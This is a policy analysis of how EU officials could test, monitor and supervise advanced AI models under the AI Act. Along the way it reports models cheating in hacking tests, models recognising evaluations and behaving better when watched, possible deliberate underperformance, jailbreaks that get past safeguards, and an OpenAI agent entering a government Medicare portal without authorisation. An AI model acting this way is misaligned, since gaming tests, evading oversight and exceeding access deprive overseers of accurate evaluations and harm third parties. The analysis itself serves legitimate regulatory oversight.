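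A contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take it into account. This flexibility is sensible, since the people who best understand advanced models have often worked with the companies that make them. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report under terms that let the company veto publication. The Commission would have to weigh such a relationship, but if it had to exclude everyone with similar ties, the remaining experts might never have seen an unreleased model.

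Companies have reason to worry about these tests. The weights of a leading model may be a developer's most valuable asset, and copying them to other servers gives thieves another target. In *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the law firm CMS drew providers' attention to the "breadth of potential access powers" in the March draft and advised them to prepare early. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, instead welcomed the draft as a way to make rigorous, independent tests possible, and suggested seven improvements (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

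Under the final text, experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them. A provider can object to an expert in writing. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it against attack and delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation applies the same duties to outside experts.

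These rules protect trade secrets better than they protect model weights from theft. An expert must have "appropriate" security protocols, but Articles 2 to 4 set no standard for them, and measures suited to a confidential report would be far too weak for the weights of a leading model. A provider's objection ends an expert's appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

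It is usually safest for officials to leave the weights with the company and run, or even retrain, the model on the company's own machines. Because the company controls those machines, officials would need to check that it had given them the right model and had not kept a hidden record of the test. Copying the weights makes sense only when officials have specific reasons to distrust the machines.

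### What government testers have found

No results from an Article 92 test are public, so the AI Office can't be judged on them. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a good deal, including its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems.

The AI Security Institute wrote sets of biology and chemistry questions and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. It found that models had far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up in chemistry. The institute cautioned that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as a trained researcher in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and find out why an experiment failed.

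Other abilities rose from a low base. According to CMS, the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025, and on hour-long software tasks from under 5% to over 40%. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general method of defeating a model's safeguards increased from minutes to several hours. The UK government acknowledged that the testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system.

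The most detailed results are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. For the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers first gave the model separate puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

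They then tried Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

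A supervisor needs to know both how large these abilities are and how fast they are growing. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, testers estimated how long each of their hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculated the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have since exceeded that trend. The institute had timed humans on only about a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Still, METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

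The American testing centre publishes much less. One of its published evaluations, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), covered models whose weights anyone can download, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US commerce secretary used the findings to warn against foreign AI, which is a reason for a second government to repeat the test. This would be easy to arrange because the weights are public.

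### When a test gives too low a score

Testers can underestimate a model by allowing it too few tokens. In the May study, the institute allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledged that this "understates" what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon for them. In the network simulations, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

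A fixed budget suits a researcher who wants to follow a trend, but a supervisor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should use at least as large a budget as a determined attacker would, and try several sets of tools. In the example at the start of this section, officials could run the 40 tasks with limits of one, three and ten hours. If the score were still rising at ten hours, they would know that the true score was higher than any they had measured.

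Other features of a test inflate the result. The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, but not that it could attack a bank. The institute plans to add active defences.

Models also sometimes get the right answer by breaking the rules. The Decoder reports that all five models in another of the institute's studies cheated in some hacking tests, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Officials who looked only at scores could credit a model with a skill it had not used. But they should not simply discard these runs, because supervisors also want to know whether a model will take forbidden shortcuts.

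### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models have improved greatly since, so these figures are more likely to understate the problem today than to overstate it.

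A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Anthropic looked for such an effect in 2025 and reported the results in its system card (a published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model worked. In some cases, misaligned behaviour became more common. The size of the effect is uncertain because the intervention may also have disturbed the model in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere.

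The experiment also shows why the last row of the access table matters. Officials with only an interface could make their tests more realistic, for example by using real customers' requests, but they would have to guess whether the model had recognised the test. With access to the model's internal state, they could look for signs of recognition and repeat the test with those signs suppressed. Few people know how to do this well, and most of them work for AI companies. Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour, because a model has to underperform deliberately to hide a skill but can appear well behaved just by following its training.

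### When the model changes first

The institute reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but that finding was out of date within weeks. Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. The second improvement could easily be luck, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because even one success shows that the model can carry out the attack.

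Slow procedures can leave test results out of date. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than half in the three months that officials might spend consulting the Board, appointing experts and writing up the results. The AI Office can reduce the delay by building its tests and approving its experts before it chooses a model to test.

It should also record which version it tested. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, changes if the company alters even one weight. When the fingerprint changes, officials could rerun a small set of the most important tests within a day or two and repeat the full evaluation only if the results have changed.

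### Staff and money

This kind of test is not especially expensive. Ten attempts at a network simulation, at 100 million tokens each, use a billion tokens, which cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. It is harder to find people who can design the simulation, notice cheating and argue with a company's engineers about the result.

In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people to implement the Act within a year. By July 2026 the Office had 145. A Commission official said that 34 of them worked in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In a reply to a member of parliament, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff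 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Fortune (2026) described this expansion as already under way, but the funding depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) attaches the same condition to its plan to hire some 40 contract staff during 2027, most of them for the two units. If all 38 posts went to those units, they would have 110 people. Pour Demain, in the report Christoph cites, wanted 160 for general-purpose models alone, and the compliance unit also has other work.

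Britain's AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI in a job advertisement titled *Expression of Interest*. It has no law to enforce, so it can put nearly all of its effort into research and testing. The AI Office's technical staff, by contrast, must also read Model Reports, hold talks with companies and follow up on their promises.

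Outside contractors can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Office prepared a tender worth €9.08 million, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. Five of its six lots each cover a type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation
- wider social risks

Contractors are to model each of these risks, build tests for it and monitor developments. The sixth lot pays for software that can run many tests on AI agents, which would let officials start testing quickly. The lots average about €1.5 million each. That can buy useful tools, but tools for testing hacking ability go out of date quickly, as the British institute found when the newest models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

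Hiring may be a tighter limit than money. Euronews (2025) reported that the Office advertised for a scientific adviser on model testing in late 2024 and was still looking in May 2025. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, was appointed only in time for the start of enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

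The new contract staff must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general entrance test. They start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. These conditions exclude most British and American specialists and may put off Europeans with better offers. The AI Security Institute in London offers £65,000 to £145,000 a year to people who look for weaknesses in AI systems.

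The scientific panel partly avoids this problem, since its members include Americans, Britons and Canadians, and the Commission can appoint them to run a test without a new call. But they have other jobs, and a serious test can take weeks of full-time work. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems right for testing, because officials would learn more from a thorough hacking test of one leading model, repeated whenever the model changes, than from a brief look at thirty.

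## Watching a model after release

Even a thorough test covers only a small share of what a model does once millions of people use it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, and its developer tests it with 10,000 conversations that resemble ordinary use. The chance that the test reveals the failure is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%. If the released model then has 10 million conversations a day, it gives a dangerous answer about 100 times a day.

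A developer would need about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If it runs 10,000 and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day in a model that handles 10 million conversations daily. These figures apply to failures that nobody thought to look for. Testers who know what they are looking for can do much better, because they can concentrate on the requests most likely to cause trouble.

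The model and its surroundings also change. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each answer, and customers may fine-tune it. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) points out that even an unchanged model can fall out of compliance, because users start making requests that nobody anticipated during testing.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office, where Claude lost money. A later version, with better oversight tools and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better there. The same system then moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A supervisor who had seen only the later results from Anthropic's office would have expected it to do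 well there too.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". For companies that sign the Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* turns this into fixed deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
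|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a well-founded suspicion is enough to require a report. Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach can spread while the company investigates and the cause of a death takes longer to establish. New York's single limit of 72 hours is shorter than all of these deadlines except the first.

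The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It analyses the root cause and includes any related pattern the company found in its monitoring, such as a series of near misses. A near miss alone does not require an incident report, but it can require the company to update its Model Report.

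Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, will report separately to national authorities. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for them in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the draft's purposes for reporting, which include early warning and timely correction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these providers generally have 15 days to report, or 10 if the system may have caused a death. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, they would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. A report of a power cut might therefore go to a cybersecurity authority, and the AI Office would see it only if somebody passed it on.

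The main weakness of all these deadlines is that they start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

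The harm was therefore small, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal. | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. | 54 |
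| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it. | 9 |

Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for the first 54 days, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. A reporting deadline would have helped with the next 29 days. Under the Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, a company that became aware on 12 August would have had to report by 17 August.

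The government was mainly responsible for the last nine days of delay, although OpenAI contributed by writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office. A named contact, with someone on duty at all hours, would have been an inexpensive remedy.

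ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), likewise called the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate", but found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for an incident of this kind.

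The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as breaches. In November the government announced plans to create a regulator and require companies to report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The plans include "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is expected in 2027.

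The EU's rules might not have worked better. The Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. But the agent got into the portal during internal training and evaluation, so a company could argue that the AI Act's research exemption freed it from any duty to report. The EU could remove this doubt by stating that the exemption ends when a model under test affects somebody outside the company.

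### What the provider can see

The provider usually knows more than anyone else about how people use its model, because most conversations pass through its servers. Signatories of the Code must monitor their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting feedback from users, paying people who find faults, searching online forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and monitoring reasoning that the model does not show to users. A signatory must consider these methods but does not have to use any particular one, so officials should ask which methods it uses and what it has learned from each.

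Software can scan every conversation, but rare failures are hard to pick out. Suppose a filter catches 90 of the 100 dangerous answers a day in the opening example and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. It raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one flag in 100 marks a dangerous answer. If the company's staff read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations a day, they will find four or five dangerous answers. They can find more by starting with the flags that the filter scores as most serious.

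Filters can also be much less accurate than this. Dussert tested four language models, small enough to run on a laptop, as judges of compliance, using yes-or-no checklists on 49 pairs of requests and answers. The models agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. A leading developer's filter should do better than such small models, but the effect of question order is large enough to justify comparing any filter with human judgments before relying on its counts.

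A company can also study how people use its model without its staff reading individual chats. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software then groups similar summaries. Analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. The tool helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing text to push websites up search rankings, a pattern that is hard to see in any single conversation.

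The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare failures. In a sample of a million conversations, a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations appears about ten times. If those ten conversations concern different subjects, they never form a group. Grouped data are therefore better for noticing new kinds of users and uses than for finding rare failures. For example, they can show that many people have started to ask a general chatbot about their medicine doses.

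Providers cannot see some uses of their models. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from keeping their conversations. Providers also rarely learn what happens after a conversation ends. For example, someone who falls ill after following bad medical advice is unlikely to return to the chatbot and report it.

### What outsiders notice

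Companies that build on a model may notice faults that its provider has missed, and the AI Act lets them complain to the AI Office. Signatories must tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents. But people harmed by an AI product often don't know which model it uses, so complaints will come mostly from businesses and from users with technical knowledge.

Employees can reveal what a company knows and has chosen not to report. The Code mentions protection from retaliation only as one example of a healthy culture, so the stronger protection comes from the EU's general whistleblower law. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter considered the existing protections too limited. They recommended a dedicated channel for AI, with anonymous communication and response deadlines. The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November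 2025. Employees can still report only what someone inside the company has noticed, which in the Medicare case would have left out the first weeks.

Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect cases that companies have not reported to any authority. They rely heavily on the press, so they reflect what journalists find interesting. A lawsuit over a chatbot may produce hundreds of articles, while a series of small errors in a hospital's software may produce none. The number of entries may rise because AI has become more dangerous or because newspapers have hired more reporters to cover it.

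Independent researchers can test a suspicion directly. Once a model is released, the Code requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions, its reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

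The company still sets the selection criteria, and it need not give this access for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Researchers can prove that a failure exists and that others can reproduce it, but they cannot tell how often it happens in ordinary use because they do not see customers' interactions with the model.

### Live data from the provider

Most of this information reaches officials days or months after the event, but the European Commission's implementing regulation also covers information that a provider shares in real time or nearly so. Under Article 14(4), the Commission decides how the provider sends this information and for how long. It may first invite the provider to propose another method.

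The rule appears among provisions on electronic signatures and damaged files, and it does not specify which data a company must share. The Commission would probably have to base its demand on another power, such as its power to request information. A company could object that a permanent feed goes far beyond a request for particular facts. A feed limited to the 90 days after a major release or a serious incident would be easier to defend, and it would cover the periods when officials most need one.

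A useful feed could be quite small. Each day, the provider could report, for each version of the model, how many conversations and agent sessions took place, how many its filters flagged, and how many its staff confirmed as failures. Officials could then see within a day or two that an update had doubled the rate of some failure.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to oversee AI agents or intervene in their actions. Their argument is persuasive for agents that can do damage within minutes, but a feed would only partly solve the problem. Daily counts would not have stopped the agent at the Medicare portal, but they could have shortened the 54 days before anyone knew, if OpenAI's filters had flagged the session. The AI Office also has too few people to watch dozens of feeds, so software would have to compare the numbers and alert an official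 when they change.

### Turning reports into a signal

Raw numbers of reports can mislead. Suppose that in one month the AI Office receives 40 reports that company A's agent changed or deleted data without permission, and 10 such reports about company B's agent. Company A looks four times as bad. Officials then work through the reports:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 10 |
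| Reports that fit the definition | 30 | 8 |
| Separate events, without duplicates | 18 | 6 |
| Agent sessions that month | 6 million | 1 million |
| Events per million sessions | 3 | 6 |
| Events expected from earlier months | 8 | No history |

The Office has to define an incident before it can count them. If it counts only cases in which an agent altered something its user had not authorised it to touch, a wrong answer in a chat does not qualify. All companies have to use the same definition, or a careful company that counts minor slips will look worse than a careless one that ignores them.

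The provider, the customer and a newspaper may all report the same event, so officials can match reports by date, model and affected system to find duplicates. Dividing the number of events by the number of sessions reverses the ranking, because company B has a third as many events but twice the rate. Only the companies know how many sessions they had, which is one reason to require that number in a feed. But with just six events, company B's true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per million sessions, so officials can't yet say that its agent is worse.

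The clearer warning is company A's increase in events. At its past rate, it would have had about eight this month. If the events are independent, the chance of 18 or more is about one in 600. Something has probably changed, possibly because of an update, a new group of customers, or a news story that prompted more people to report.

The Office should decide in advance what triggers a follow-up. For a baseline of eight events, it could set the threshold at 16 or more, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. If it checks 30 models each month for ten kinds of failure, it makes 3,600 comparisons a year and can expect about 30 false alarms at that threshold. This is tolerable if the first response is a short call to the company. A single credible report of a death or an attack on a power grid should be enough to trigger a follow-up.

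A company that monitors carefully will find more failures than one that barely looks, so penalties based on the number of reports would reward companies for not looking. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps. Officials should also be suspicious of very low numbers of reports, and ask a company that reports no failures how it searched for them.

### What medicines regulators learned

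Medicines regulators have faced the same problem for decades. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators have therefore long relied on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale.

Most side effects of drugs are never reported to regulators. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many reactions went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Some studies of general practice found that doctors reported serious reactions more reliably, but 80% still went unreported. In hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

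Regulators cannot correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. If 82% of drug reactions go unreported, each report represents between five and six reactions, but at 98% it represents 50. The share that goes unreported also changes with publicity and with how new a drug is, so a rise in reports does not necessarily mean a rise in harm.

This was one reason regulators moved to active surveillance, in which they search health records themselves. In 2007 the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build such a system, which became known as Sentinel. Insurers and hospital networks keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, which each runs on its own data, and gets back mainly summary results. Because the records include patients who took a drug and had no problem, the FDA can estimate how often problems occur,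 which it can't do from voluntary reports alone.

The FDA approved dabigatran, a drug against blood clots, in 2010, and reports of serious bleeding soon accumulated. The agency used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older standard drug, and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily with the new drug because they already knew that warfarin causes it. A later study of older patients found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran but less in the brain. Sentinel's records gave a better answer than the reports, but the first analysis did not settle the matter.

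AI supervisors can copy the method only in part. A doctor records a patient's bleeding whether or not anyone suspects a drug, but nobody keeps a general record of the harm that follows bad advice from a chatbot. Searching conversations can therefore reveal dangerous answers but seldom their consequences. A drug also keeps the same formula for years, while a model may change every few weeks, so officials have only a short baseline for each version. Criminals can also try to avoid detection by spreading a dangerous request over several accounts, a problem that does not arise when monitoring a drug's side effects.

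In some ways, AI is easier to monitor than drugs. A drug company never sees most of its patients, but most use of an AI model runs through the provider's own systems, so the provider can count failures automatically. It can also release a new version to a random 5% of users first and compare them with the rest, which is close to a clinical trial.

Officials could measure under-reporting directly, which medicines regulators cannot do because they can't deliberately cause side effects in patients. Suppose officials have the power to test the model and use accounts that look like ordinary customers' to hold 200 conversations in which it reliably fails. If the company's monitoring flags 150 of them, it catches about 75% of such failures, so 300 genuine failures in its records would suggest a true total of about 400. This method would overstate the detection rate for failures unlike the test cases,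 but it would still be much better than guessing whether to multiply the recorded failures by five or by 50.

### How much officials need to see

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies give them trade secrets. An authority that could read every conversation would have a means of mass surveillance, and its copy of the data would attract thieves. People might also stop asking about the subjects they most need help with. But if the authority sees no conversations, it has to trust the developer's account, and people harmed by undetected failures also deserve protection.

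Sentinel's arrangement seems the best compromise. The company keeps the conversations and answers officials' questions with counts. Officials can then learn important facts about the model, such as that it gave three dangerous answers about explosives on Tuesday, without learning who asked. Counts become sensitive when officials break them down by town, age or occupation, but they would rarely need to do so.

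Regulators should see the text of conversations only when the counts or a serious incident give them a reason. They could then read a limited number of conversations, with names removed, on the company's premises. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because someone who mentions a rare disease and a small town may still be easy to identify. The Code already allows companies to redact incident reports where other EU laws, such as those on data protection, require it.

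Companies also want to protect their secrets, such as how many people use each product. Once the European Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, in which case the company has a week to object. These rules strike a reasonable balance, but they don't apply to routine monitoring, where officials may want to warn other companies about a fault long before any proceedings begin.

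Monitoring is hardest when business customers forbid the provider to keep their conversations. Some are hospitals and law firms with good reasons for the ban, but a criminal could ask for the same terms. The provider can still run a filter during each conversation and store only a count of failures. Officials would see that failures had increased, but would have no conversations to read to find out why.

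## Overseeing a model that sits beneath many applications

Several companies may stand between a foundation model's provider and the people whom the model affects, and each knows things that the others don't.

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Company B fine-tunes it on financial documents and sells its version to company C, which builds a tool that reads loan applications and scores them from 0 to 100. Bank D uses the scores to decide who gets a loan. After some months, D's staff notice that people who recently took parental leave get low scores, although those who received loans repaid them as reliably as other borrowers.

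Any of the four companies could have caused this. A's training data may link gaps in employment with unreliability, or B's old loan files may reflect past prejudice. C may have told the tool to penalise any drop in income. D may have set its cut-off badly.

A paired test would narrow down the source of the fault. A tester could take 1,000 applications that mention parental leave, make a copy of each in which the applicant worked through those months on the same pay, and score both versions. Suppose the two scores differ by more than ten points in 19% of pairs with C's tool, 18% with B's model alone and 16% with A's original model. Most of the fault then comes from A's model, and other products that use it probably share the fault. If the scores from A's model had differed that much in only 2% of pairs, B's fine-tuning would be the most likely cause. D can test only the finished tool. C can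 also test B's model, but it can test A's model only if A gives it access.

The AI Act gives each company different duties, some of which start later:

| Company | What it can see | What it must tell others now | What it must tell others once the high-risk rules apply | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, model | Its training data and tests, and some use if the model runs on its servers | Documentation for C, and for the AI Office on request | Also the information C needs, by written agreement, if A supplies C | AI Office |
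| B, fine-tuning | Its own data and tests | Probably nothing | The information C needs, by written agreement | Unclear now; later a national authority |
| C, credit tool | Its instructions to the model and its test results | Nothing about this fault | Instructions for D, and serious incidents to the authorities | National market surveillance authority |
| D, bank | Applications, scores and repayments | Nothing under the AI Act | Risks and serious incidents to C and the authorities | National financial supervisor |

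The Commission does not treat B as the provider of a new model, because B used far less than a third of the original training compute. On a strict reading, B is not a downstream provider either, because it sells a model and the Act defines a downstream provider as a company that provides an AI system. B would therefore owe C no documentation and have no right to any from A.

### What A owes the companies downstream

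Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, a foundation model's developer must prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and keep it up to date. It must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties. The minimum contents, listed in the consolidated law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, input formats and licence, and, where applicable, the origin of its training data.

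The AI Office can see more than downstream companies can, because the technical documentation it may request also covers A's main design choices, its methods for detecting bias and the results of its evaluations. The list for downstream companies includes neither test results nor known faults. C could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them, but A could reply that some of the details are trade secrets. A must also keep the documents current, but Article 53 does not require A to alert C when it discovers a fault, so C has to keep checking.

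A company that builds an application on another developer's model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) of the EU AI Act if it thinks the developer has broken the rules. The company must give a contact at the developer, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why it believes the developer infringed them (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

This right is limited because a biased model does not in itself infringe the Act. A provider whose model poses no systemic risk has duties about documentation and copyright, but Article 53 does not require it to remove a bias against parents. C's best complaint would be that A's documentation concealed a limitation. C may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. Article 89 also sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond.

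D cannot use this route because it only deploys the tool. Under Article 85, however, anyone who believes a company has infringed the Act, including D and the rejected applicants, can complain to a national market surveillance authority.

### How a national authority can reach the model

Once the high-risk rules apply, the national authority can obtain C's documentation and data sets, and it can ask for C's source code if those are not enough. An equality body can get the documentation through the same authority and ask it to arrange a test, but neither body learns much about A's model from these powers.

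If an authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to get information about a model but still cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it, the authority can request the information from the AI Office under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Under Article 88(2), the authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's developer, for example to test the model. This request must be necessary and proportionate, and the Commission has no deadline for responding.

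Suppose the authority learns that the fault comes from A's model. If the authority finds that C's tool breaks the law, it must order C to correct the tool within 15 working days at most. C can change its instructions, add a filter or drop the model, but it can't repair the model for anyone else. If 200 other products use the same model, each will need its own correction unless A acts.

National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. In principle, the AI Office could therefore notice that three countries had reported the same fault in tools from three different companies. It would recognise the connection much sooner if every report named the underlying model.

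### The gap until the high-risk rules apply

Most of C's and D's duties fall under the high-risk rules, which lawmakers postponed to December 2027 for credit tools and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement includes the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. A national authority therefore probably can't use Article 75(3) before those dates, because it covers only investigations of high-risk systems.

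If D discovers the fault in March 2027, the AI Office can already demand A's documentation. But D, which holds the evidence, does not have to tell C, A or any AI authority. Data protection and banking law still apply to the bank and give its customers some protection, but they do not require anyone to report a fault to the company that trained the model.

Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly. These are good reasons to postpone detailed testing and documentation requirements, but weaker reasons to postpone a bank's duty to warn its supplier about a fault, which requires no technical standard.

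The gap will last much longer for some tools. If C puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until C significantly changes the tool's design. C can keep selling copies in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a tool for a private bank has no final deadline. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has a good reason to launch it before 2 December 2027.

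### If C changes the model without telling D

In February 2028, C replaces B's model with a cheaper one from another developer. The tool keeps its name and appearance, but D's earlier tests no longer show how it behaves.

Replacing the model looks like a significant design change, which would bring an older tool under the high-risk rules. If the rules already cover the tool, the replacement may count as a "substantial modification", depending on whether C's original assessment allowed for the change and whether the change affects the tool's compliance. In both cases C makes the first judgment, and it saves money by deciding that the change is minor.

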